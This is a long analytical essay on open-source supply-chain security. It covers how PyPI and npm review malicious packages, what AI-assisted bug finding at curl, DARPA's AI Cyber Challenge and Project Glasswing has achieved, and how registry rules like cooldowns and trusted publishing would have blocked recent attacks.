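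Reviewers have benefited when many malicious packages were copies from the same campaign. AWS dealt with the 150,000 tea.xyz packages as one campaign. In 2024, two campaigns accounted for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 reports that came through PyPI's new reporting system. That may be why so many cases took less than a minute, since a reviewer hardly needs to study a package they recognize as a copy. The one-minute figure is therefore a poor guide to how long 1,000 unrelated packages would take.

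Xygeni's *Malicious Code Digest 79* (2026) describes a PyPI package that went from its first version to nearly 80 malicious ones in about 30 minutes, and calls this too fast for any manual review. A person couldn't read each version in that time, but doesn't need to, because one decision can quarantine the whole project. The same digest mentions eight well-made npm packages that did nothing harmful for a day before they attacked, and these may well have taken analysts more time than the nearly 80 PyPI versions.

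AI could make campaigns harder to recognise. AWS warns that attackers can rename, restructure and re-encrypt every copy, which leaves "no single stable signature to match". A campaign of 800 packages would then look like 800 small, unrelated incidents, and outside researchers would have to divide their attention among them. When attackers poisoned Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI in November 2026, eight security companies published reports on it, according to The Hacker News (2026). An obscure package with code unlike any other would probably get none.

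There are two reasons to doubt that this will happen on a large scale. One is that attackers have to vary more than the code, which is now nearly free to change. They also need separate accounts, servers and habits, which still take money and care. Packages that look unrelated may still come from accounts created in the same hour, use the same email provider or send stolen data to the same server. PyPI responded to the 160 projects of June 2024 with a single rule about email addresses, which would have worked just as well if every project had contained different code.

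Campaigns also do not yet seem to be multiplying faster than publishing in general, since Databricks found that their number stayed steady relative to all npm publishing. If that continues, campaigns will roughly double when publishing doubles, which is closer to the first forecast than to the third. However, the researchers could count a campaign only after they had recognised that its packages belonged together. If attackers disguised the connection well, their campaign would be counted as several smaller ones or missed entirely.

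### Who pays for review

The registries pay nothing for much of the review work. Security companies scan every new package because their customers pay them to, and some pass on what they find. Volunteers like Mankowski do it for the satisfaction. Fiedler told Kennedy that PyPI has no commercial relationship with the people who report malicious packages to it. This arrangement has worked well, but neither the companies nor the volunteers are obliged to continue it.

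GitHub pays npm's reviewers and can hire more if its parent company, Microsoft, agrees. PyPI depends on donors. Amazon Web Services and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, funded Fiedler's job and the malware reporting project in 2023. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, now supports both Fiedler's job and Larson's. PyPI also introduced paid accounts for companies in 2023, partly in the hope of paying for staff who could answer requests faster than volunteers.

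Alpha-Omega has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). In March 2026 the foundation announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF will manage. That is a large sum for open-source security, but it is mainly for handling vulnerability reports rather than reviewing packages for malware. AWS says the money is meant to help projects with a surge of AI-generated reports, which concern accidental flaws in legitimate software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

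Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June with many of the same companies, also provides a shared team to fix flaws and coordinate when details become public. Alpha-Omega supplies the initial funding, according to SecurityBrief, and Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody maintains. That could indirectly help against malware, since abandoned packages are easy to take over, but Akrites does not review what strangers upload to a registry.

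Anthropic's $1.5 million is a much smaller sum, but it is the funding most directly relevant to PyPI's review queue. The Python Software Foundation will receive the money over two years and must also use it to support other work. The foundation plans to build tools for checking every upload, along with a collection of known malware for designing and testing those tools. The gift came at a good time, because the foundation had withdrawn an application for a US National Science Foundation grant the previous October (Willison, 2026).

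Judging by 2023, PyPI needs both new scanning tools and someone on call over Christmas, though donors may find it easier to pay for the tools. A scanner that reads every upload will find more malware overnight, but unless PyPI trusts it to quarantine packages automatically, the alerts will wait until an administrator is available.

### Figures that would test the forecast

Over the next two years, PyPI will most likely keep up with reports on ordinary days and fall behind in occasional surges. Reports could rise to 4,000 a year, or 11 a day, and reviewing them at 10 minutes each would still take less than two hours a day. If this forecast is right, PyPI's annual reviews for 2026 and 2027 should show that it handled about 90% of reports within 24 hours, as it did in 2025. The forecast would be wrong if that share fell below 80% without a cut in PyPI's staff.

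Annual percentages can hide a week when reviewers fell behind, so PyPI could also publish the number of alerts still open at the end of each month and the age of the oldest. If open alerts rose together with uploads, the first scenario would be happening. If they rose while uploads stayed level, reviewers would be spending longer on each case, as the third scenario predicts. PyPI could also publish the median handling time, separately for false alarms and real malware, which would replace the weakest guess in the model.

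The number of distinct campaigns is harder to obtain, but the data needed to count them is becoming public. In August 2026, GitHub announced in *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* that its malware advisories now cover eight ecosystems, using data that the OpenSSF collects. Researchers could group the packages in this data by shared code, accounts and servers, and count the groups each month. They would need to keep the grouping method fixed, because a better method would merge campaigns that an older one had counted separately.

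PyPI should also report how many automatic quarantines its administrators later reverse. By the end of 2024, when people made every quarantine decision, it had reversed one of about 140. If the share rose to one in ten, PyPI would be keeping its queue short by inconveniencing honest developers.

Three numbers would be enough to start assessing whether review can keep up on npm: how many packages the publish-time scan holds for human review each day, how long they wait, and how many GitHub then releases as harmless. npm receives more than 3,000 new packages a day, so a scan that held 1% of them would send reviewers over 30 cases daily, not counting new versions of existing packages.

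## Whether automated bug finding helps defenders more than attackers

Much of the new money for open-source security pays for handling reports of accidental flaws, which are a different problem from malicious packages. A flaw is a mistake in legitimate code. An attacker has to find it and work out how to exploit it, and the developers want to fix it with a patch. A malicious package does what its author intended, so the registry has to remove it. A tool that is good at finding flaws can still miss malicious packages, because a program that steals passwords may contain no programming mistakes.

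Automated bug finding matters for malicious packages mainly because of takeovers of packages that people already trust. Attackers poison these packages through flaws in build and publishing systems, as prt-scan and hackerbot-claw did by using mistakes in projects' automated tests. Defenders can search the same systems and fix the flaws first, or search incoming code for anything a contributor planted.

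### One flaw in curl, from discovery to installation

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain copies of it, perhaps 20 to 30 billion in all. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, writes publicly about most of what happens to it, so outsiders can follow a single flaw through every stage.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it gave access only to selected organizations. Somebody with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code. The resulting report reached the project on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). AI helps both sides equally at this stage, because curl's code is public and an attacker with the same model could have run the same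 scan.

curl's security team then spent several hours on the five findings. Three described limits that curl's documentation already mentioned, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. For a real one, the team has to judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, write a public explanation, and keep the person who reported it informed. An attacker also has to check that a flaw is real but can skip nearly everything else. AI can draft the patch and the explanation, though somebody still has to check both.

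The team held the fix until the next scheduled release in late June, about seven weeks after the report, and kept the details secret until then. It moves faster when a flaw is dangerous. Stenberg (2026) writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that after a report of a serious flaw, the team moved its next release up from the end of October to 14 October and planned to warn Linux distributions and paying customers beforehand.

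Attackers can also compare a patched release with the previous version to find the flaw it fixed. At this stage, AI helps attackers more than defenders, because a model that writes exploits quickly shortens the time before attacks begin. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that models like Mythos Preview make any delay between discovering a flaw and installing the fix more dangerous.

Installing a fix can be the slowest step, and it is the one AI speeds up least. A large US power company asked Stenberg to help update a vulnerable copy of curl's library that it had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because thousands of Windows programs install their own copies, and only whoever built a particular copy can safely replace it. The company had to find out which program had installed it.

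A simple calculation shows why this delay matters. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable copies receive the patch every *h* days. Then

share still vulnerable after *t* days = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

As a hypothetical example, if the number of vulnerable copies halves every 30 days after a patch is released and attackers need 40 days to write a working exploit, 40% of copies are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. If AI cuts the 40 days to 2, the share rises to 95%. To bring it back to 40%, users would have to install patches 20 times as fast, with half of them updating within a day and a half. Packages can spread that fast when installers fetch new versions automatically, but poisoned releases then spread just as fast.

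### What the AI Cyber Challenge tested

The largest public test of automated defense is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours. They searched real open-source programs in C and Java into which the organizers had inserted flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The contest rewarded repair more than discovery, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for proof that a flaw existed.

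DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

About half of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues gave the same programs to an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws under ideal conditions. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement. In 15 of those 22, the system had to examine a recent change to the code rather than the whole program. A maintainer reviewing a stranger's contribution has the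 same task, so this result is encouraging for defense against takeovers.

The scores overstate how reliable the patches were. The researchers also gave two basic AI agents proof of each flaw and asked for a fix. One agent's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that 20 of them were wrong. Of the other agent's 57 passing patches, 26 were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Both agents ran on a model from February 2025, and newer models should do better. The agents used $341 of model time, while checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

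The contest's closest equivalent to malicious packages was a few planted backdoors. The basic agents could remove three of them, but a "flag" label in the code gave those three away. Nobody produced a valid patch for another backdoor that the organizers had disguised. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) cites the XZ Utils backdoor as the case that undermined open source's assumption of well-meaning contributors. The contest's method would work for only some such attacks, because systems usually proved a flaw by making the program crash or behave abnormally, and a package that secretly sends passwords to an attacker may appear to run normally.

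The teams also found real flaws that nobody had inserted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers who checked the findings by hand reproduced 27 issues, but some had already been fixed and others were not security problems under the affected project's own rules. One team, FuzzingBrain, has since used its system to find 62 vulnerabilities in 26 other projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and patched 36. The patched share, 58%, is high for reports from outsiders.

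### Finding flaws before anyone else does

Defenders gain most when they find a flaw before it appears in a release, because then no user has to install a fix. In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found a memory error in an unreleased version of SQLite, a database built into most phones, and the developers fixed it the same day. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about and that Google expected them to use soon. That discovery also depended on Google's intelligence about the attackers, so it is weaker evidence for bug finding by itself.

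Smaller companies had similar tools before Mythos Preview existed. The OpenSSL project, whose library encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve new vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026. An AI system from the security company AISLE had found all twelve, according to the company's account in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026).

The number of vulnerabilities found rose much further with Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access program for defenders, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also judged the model a step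 up from its predecessors, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

It is harder to say how much of this came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting one. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

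Every available test of finding flaws was too easy to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations published. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and such a sudden increase in spending on searches would itself turn up more vulnerabilities. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage comes more from raising fewer false alarms and ranking its findings better.

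The model is clearly better at exploiting flaws but not clearly better at finding them, which is awkward for defenders. Defenders use exploits mainly to prove that a suspected flaw is real, which is probably one reason there were fewer false alarms. But attackers cannot do without exploits, and the early-access program was meant to delay their access to a model like this.

### Thousands of reports and far fewer patches

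Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source projects directly for bugs, and it publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, has a copy of the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
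| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with patches doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, there were about 21 new reports and 3 new patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws outstanding in November, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Some of the 4,458 need no patch, or already have one that Anthropic missed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Others describe real bugs that a maintainer has good reason to leave alone. Many reports were also recent. On the other hand, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix has landed in the project's code, whether or not any user has installed it (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

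In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. But only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported had been patched by then, and the average leaves out the slow cases that were still open, so the typical wait was probably much longer. Anthropic also pointed out that most of its reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details, and it expected many more patches soon. The total reached 421 around the end of August, but patches came at about three a day both before and after the May statement.

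Reports also wait in a second queue before they reach maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. That left up to about 4,100 confirmed findings waiting, some of them duplicates. Anthropic blames its own limited capacity and that of the maintainers, some of whom have asked it to slow down.

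The most detailed outside criticism comes from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, published by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Garrity found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public record when Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary, and he found that more findings had been withdrawn than fixed. He also calculates that less than 1% of all findings had been fixed, which is a little unfair because most had never reached a maintainer who could fix them.

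Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. At those rates, a maintainer who receives ten reports will see about nine marked high or critical, and will have to read them all to find the five or so they would rate that way themselves.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicate discoveries waste defenders' time. They also suggest that attackers may be finding the same flaws. That overlap favors defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe noted, but only once a patch is out.

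Companies repairing their own software have moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal process of private reporting. This fits Murphy and Stone's expectation that well-staffed organizations will benefit first. Staffing seems to matter more here than how capable the model is.

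### From false reports to too many good ones

At curl, AI first made bug reports worse. Reports described functions that did not exist or treated harmless code as dangerous. Fewer than one in twenty was useful, according to the summary of Stenberg's talk in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. curl paid for valid reports, so people had a reason to send anything that looked plausible. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it, according to LWN. He banned some, but they could return under new names, and publicly shaming others helped only a little.

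The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had largely gone by April. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the number of reports had doubled, nearly all showed signs of AI help, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Developers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and dozens of other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same change. Better models and the end of the rewards probably each explain part of the improvement. Because curl changed its policy just as the models were improving, its figures don't show how much each contributed.

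If the useful share rose from 5% to 15% while the number of reports doubled, curl would be confirming about six times as many vulnerabilities as before. That would help its users but give its maintainers more work. A maintainer who recognises an invented function can reject the report in a minute, but a detailed and plausible report takes effort to check even when it is wrong. Stenberg told readers of his weekly email that the project received seven reports in one week of April and confirmed one. Most of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

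By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them and worried about his own health and his colleagues'. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and several other projects did the same. They rested, caught up on other work and called the break one of the project's best decisions. Stenberg thinks it unlikely that attackers gained from it, though he admits it is too early to know.

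Accurate bug reports can wear maintainers out as much as false ones, and a worn-out maintainer may be more likely to accept a malicious change. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes security reports, proposed changes and supply-chain attacks as parts of one growing burden. The worry is plausible, but no known takeover has begun with a maintainer worn out by bug reports.

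### Whether the flaws are running out

Defenders' best long-term hope is to eventually find nearly all the flaws. curl is a good place to look for signs of this because few projects have tested their code so thoroughly. Before Mythos Preview scanned it, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year. Mythos Preview then found a single minor vulnerability, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Epoch AI inferred that the earlier tools seemed to have found everything that Mythos Preview could have.

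The following months count against that inference and suggest that the scan found little because of its own limits, not because the code was nearly clean. By early May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in total. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that the project fixed 18 more in June, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. The next release fixed 9, and Stenberg announced another 22 for 14 October. That makes 49 in little more than five months, about a fifth of all the vulnerabilities the project has published.

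Serious flaws seem to be scarce. All 18 in the June release were of medium or low severity, and the dangerous one announced for October was only the third that curl had rated "high" since 2021. A security engineer working with OpenAI spent a week examining the code and listed 22 issues, only one of which the project had confirmed as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote his email of 12 June. Defenders may therefore find all the dangerous flaws in a project like curl long before they find all the minor ones. But few projects have had anything like curl's decades of testing, and most are probably at a much earlier stage, where more searching by both sides still favors attackers.

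### How much a head start is worth

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls Project Glasswing "differential access", meaning that defenders get a dangerous ability before attackers do. Its value depends on how much defenders can finish before others catch up. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026, leading models in general would have reached its level around November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using Epoch AI's interval. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The head start was long enough for Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks, but not for most volunteer maintainers.

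Early access also didn't reach everyone it was meant for. Stenberg accepted an offer of access and signed a contract, then waited for weeks and received a report from a scan that somebody else had run. He didn't mind, since he had little time to experiment. Curl is among the most widely used programs in the world, so the maintainer of an obscure package that popular ones depend on would probably have had a harder time getting access.

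Open models weaken the case for holding a model back, because nobody can withdraw them or see what their users ask. Epoch AI reports AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program, but the result suggests that the ability to search for flaws is already widespread. Exploit writing was the rarer skill in spring 2026, so early access was most useful for delaying its spread. I don't expect the delay to last more than about a year, given how quickly models have improved.

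A longer head start would help against malicious packages only if defenders searched the right code. Anthropic lists CVE records (public entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities) for its findings, and about two-thirds of them concern memory errors, which are common in C but rare in JavaScript and Python, the main languages on npm and PyPI. Most known takeovers began with a deceived maintainer, a stolen credential or a badly configured workflow. A small minority of Anthropic's entries are more relevant, such as a flaw in Gitea, a program for hosting source code, that could expose data from other projects' repositories.

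Defenders would probably gain more by using the same models to check how popular packages are built and published. The files that control these steps are often public, and there are far fewer of them than lines of code in the packages. A maintainer can often fix a mistake by changing a few settings, which protects every user at once without anyone installing a patch.

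## What registry and installer rules can stop

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM and telnyx began with a setting of this kind. Both projects' automated builds ran the security scanner Trivy, which they identified by a label that can later point to different code. After attackers poisoned Trivy, the builds ran the poisoned copy, which exposed PyPI publishing tokens. The attackers used the tokens to release malicious versions, which installers fetched automatically. None of these steps depended much on the quality of the malicious code.

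If registry and installer rules matter more than AI models, changing those rules should have protected people from this attack whatever AI the attackers and defenders had. Several rules introduced in 2026 each block a different step of the attack.

| Rule | Step it blocks | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| npm account hold (June 2026) | Publishing soon after taking over an account | Nobody, since npm applies it to important accounts |
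| Safer GitHub workflow default (June 2026) | Running a stranger's code with a project's credentials | Projects that use an updated version of GitHub's tool |
| Trusted publishing | Stealing a stored password or token | Each maintainer |
| Staged publishing on npm (May 2026) | Releasing a version through a hijacked build system | Each maintainer |
| PyPI's 14-day limit (July 2026) | Adding a poisoned file to an old release | Nobody, since PyPI enforces it |
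| Dependency cooldown | Installing a malicious version in its first hours or days | Each user, unless the installer has a default |
| npm 12's block on install scripts (July 2026) | Running code automatically during installation | Each user who upgrades |

### What a three-day wait would have changed

PyPI quarantined LiteLLM's malicious versions after 2 hours 32 minutes and telnyx's after 3 hours 42 minutes. In its incident report, PyPI suggests a three-day cooldown, which makes an installer ignore versions newer than that. An installer with that setting, or even a four-hour cooldown, would have installed an older version of either package, because the malicious ones were quarantined before the wait ended.

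A cooldown would have mattered to the 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs that took the latest version. The others requested a particular version and so were already safe. But few Python users could easily have set a cooldown in March. Andrew Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that the installer uv had accepted a waiting period in days or weeks since December 2025, while pip, the standard installer, accepted only a fixed date, which users would have had to keep recalculating. Pip would not accept a waiting period until version 26.1, which PyPI expected in April.

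Cooldowns might also slow detection, because 13 users reported LiteLLM and people who are still waiting to install a release cannot notice problems with it. Suppose half of the 119,000 downloads had been under a cooldown. If the first report had still come after 1 hour 19 minutes, malicious downloads would have fallen to about 60,000. If the first report had instead required as many downloads as before, about 62,000, it would have come after 2 hours 38 minutes, and the quarantine would have followed at 3 hours 50 minutes, after about 90,000 downloads. The half that waited would have been safe in both cases. On the second assumption, the first report would come too late for a three-day cooldown to help only if more than 98% of downloads were under one.

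LiteLLM was fairly typical. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen credentials to poison an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The longest known exposure was two and a half days, so three days would have worked as well as seven. This is the best evidence for any of the rules, though it covers only attacks that somebody noticed and documented.

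### Keeping attackers out of accounts and builds

GitHub says that since June, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a two-factor recovery code. This hold gives the real owner time to recover the account. The attacker who took over axios in March had changed the email address, so the hold might have prevented that attack. But an attacker who neither changes the address nor uses a recovery code doesn't trigger the hold, and owners of less popular packages don't get the same protection.

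GitHub also changed a default that prt-scan and hackerbot-claw had both shown to be dangerous. Its standard tool for fetching code into a workflow now blocks a stranger's code in the riskiest situations unless the maintainer overrides the block. GitHub added this block to older versions too, so many projects received it without doing anything. However, a project that pins its tools to exact versions, as PyPI advises after the Trivy attack, gets the safer default only when it updates the pinned version.

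The new default did not protect AsyncAPI, a family of npm packages that attackers poisoned on 14 July. Microsoft (2026) traces the attack to a pull request that ran in a workflow with access to the project's credentials. Someone had demonstrated the weakness in April, and a proposed fix had been waiting for review since 17 May, but neither the fix nor the new default had reached the workflow before the attack.

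### Publishing without a stored token

The LiteLLM attackers needed a token that kept working after they had stolen it. Trusted publishing removes such tokens. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package, and the registry issues that workflow a credential that soon expires. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted it after the attack.

Adoption of trusted publishing is voluntary and uneven. According to PyPI, more than 50,000 of its projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and it accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads. Even among npm packages that attackers had previously compromised, only 14% used modern controls such as trusted publishing, according to Endor Labs, a security company cited in Crowdfund Insider's *Open-Source Software Malware Surging* (2026).

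A project gains little from trusted publishing if it leaves its old tokens active. npm lets maintainers block uploads that use a token, and Santos-Grueiro calculates that this setting would have stopped all 20 of the reconstructed releases that attackers published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 published from a taken-over account. Trusted publishing is therefore a good defense against attacks like the one on LiteLLM, which used a stolen token, but not against account takeovers like the one on axios.

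With npm's staged publishing, which is optional for now, an automated build can upload a new version, but npm does not release it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. An attacker who controls only the build system cannot release a malicious version without that approval. The rule still depends on the maintainer reading what they approve, and it offers little protection if the attacker has deceived the maintainer or controls the whole npm account.

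npm plans to make it harder to avoid both. Some npm tokens can skip two-factor login so that automated systems can publish unattended. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that from around January 2027 these tokens will no longer be able to publish directly. Maintainers who automate their releases will have to choose trusted publishing or staged publishing. Many will presumably choose trusted publishing, because it needs no approval for each release, and that leaves the build system as the obvious target.

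PyPI has closed a smaller gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Until July, anyone with a project's credentials could add a file to a release that users had trusted for years. Someone who had pinned that version by number, without recording checksums of its files, might then have received the new file. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, and it tells users not to rely on the rule until PyPI has defined exactly how a release closes.

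Restricting late additions to old releases mainly burdens maintainers who add files to support new versions of Python. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had added files for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. A query quoted in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found 1,295 projects in about a year that had added any file that late. Maintainers can publish a new version instead, so the burden seems small for a rule that nobody has to switch on.

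### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Trusted publishing can also produce provenance, a signed record of the repository, source version and workflow that a package came from. Users can check this record to see whether a release came through the project's normal process. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found provenance for only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI and the Ruby and Rust registries, depending on the registry.

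In 2026 attackers began publishing malware that passed this check. According to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the worm that hit TanStack in May was the first on record to spread packages with valid provenance. It released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. In the Red Hat attack on 1 June, someone used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches of the source code. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages passed every trust control, and that protections on the main branch made no difference because the attacker never touched that branch.

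In July, attackers also published five malicious versions of AsyncAPI packages. Microsoft points out that their provenance accurately named the repositories, source versions and workflows. But it could not show that the source had been changed without permission.

*@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) describes how, on 28 August, an outsider exploited the release workflow of a package that generates code for web applications. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attacker published ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance. According to Wiz (2026), they were available for about three hours, so a one-day cooldown would have protected users whom the provenance would have misled. Staged publishing would probably have stopped both this attack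 and AsyncAPI's, because the workflow alone could not have released anything.

Attackers used a project's own trusted publisher for only 119 of the 4,229 malicious versions (about 3%) in Santos-Grueiro's count of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. But trusted publishing didn't become generally available on npm until July 2025, so attackers had little reason to try this for most of that period. I expect the share to rise as stolen tokens become less useful.

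Provenance might help more if installers checked whether it had disappeared. The installer pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5% of attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare against, and that attackers could have satisfied the rule in 15 of the 17 reconstructed releases it flags. The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing, 14 of them because a maintainer had once published a security fix for an older version by hand.

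Trusted publishing has also had a flaw, because npm identified the approved repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. Anyone who gained control of that name could inherit the right to publish. Trusted publishing was meant to make credentials harder to abuse, but an attacker using this flaw would not have needed to steal any. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million downloads in total (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

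### What npm 12 blocks and what still runs

npm 12 changes what happens after a malicious package has reached the user. Besides unapproved install scripts, it blocks a build step that npm used to run automatically for some packages without a script, GitHub (2026) explains. The August attacker relied on that build step in eight of the ten malicious versions, so npm 12 should have stopped those from running during installation.

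Gooding (2026), writing for Socket in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, says that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at installation. Under the new default, npm skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. Some packages that need to compile a component then fail when a program tries to use them. Image-processing and browser-testing tools are among the packages that need approval.

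That convenience creates the first gap, because once a developer has approved a package, a poisoned version of it may be able to run its script as before. npm's approval tool lists each script's command but doesn't show what the script would do, so a hurried developer, or an agent told to make the build work, may approve everything. The second gap is slow upgrading. npm comes with Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. When npm 12 appeared, its developers still hoped to add it to the two long-term versions of Node, but the decision belonged to Node's release team.

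Attackers can also have their code run when a program loads the package, rather than during installation. AsyncAPI's malicious versions did this six days after npm 12 came out, and Flooding Dropper's could do the same. Microsoft thinks the AsyncAPI attackers deliberately avoided install scripts to evade security tools. Moving the harmful code takes little effort, with or without AI. The rule still helps on machines that download a package without running it, but developers usually install packages to use them.

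### Objections to cooldowns

A cooldown covers both routes because the malicious version never reaches the user. Critics worry that it also delays security fixes. One commenter on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) argued that AI-assisted exploits leave users no time to wait for a fix. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, avoid this delay by exempting security updates from the wait. Another commenter objected that an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix. Someone replied that a public vulnerability record attracts the attention an attacker wants to avoid.

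The exemption doesn't cover security fixes released before the vulnerability is disclosed, a gap that didn't come up in this exchange. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found some such fixes among Java packages. Until disclosure, they look like ordinary updates, so a cooldown delays them. But the study also found that projects usually missed this early opportunity anyway, and that most of the delay came before anyone had opened a proposal to update. Three more days hardly matter for a project that updates every few months, but they might for an internet-facing project that updates daily.

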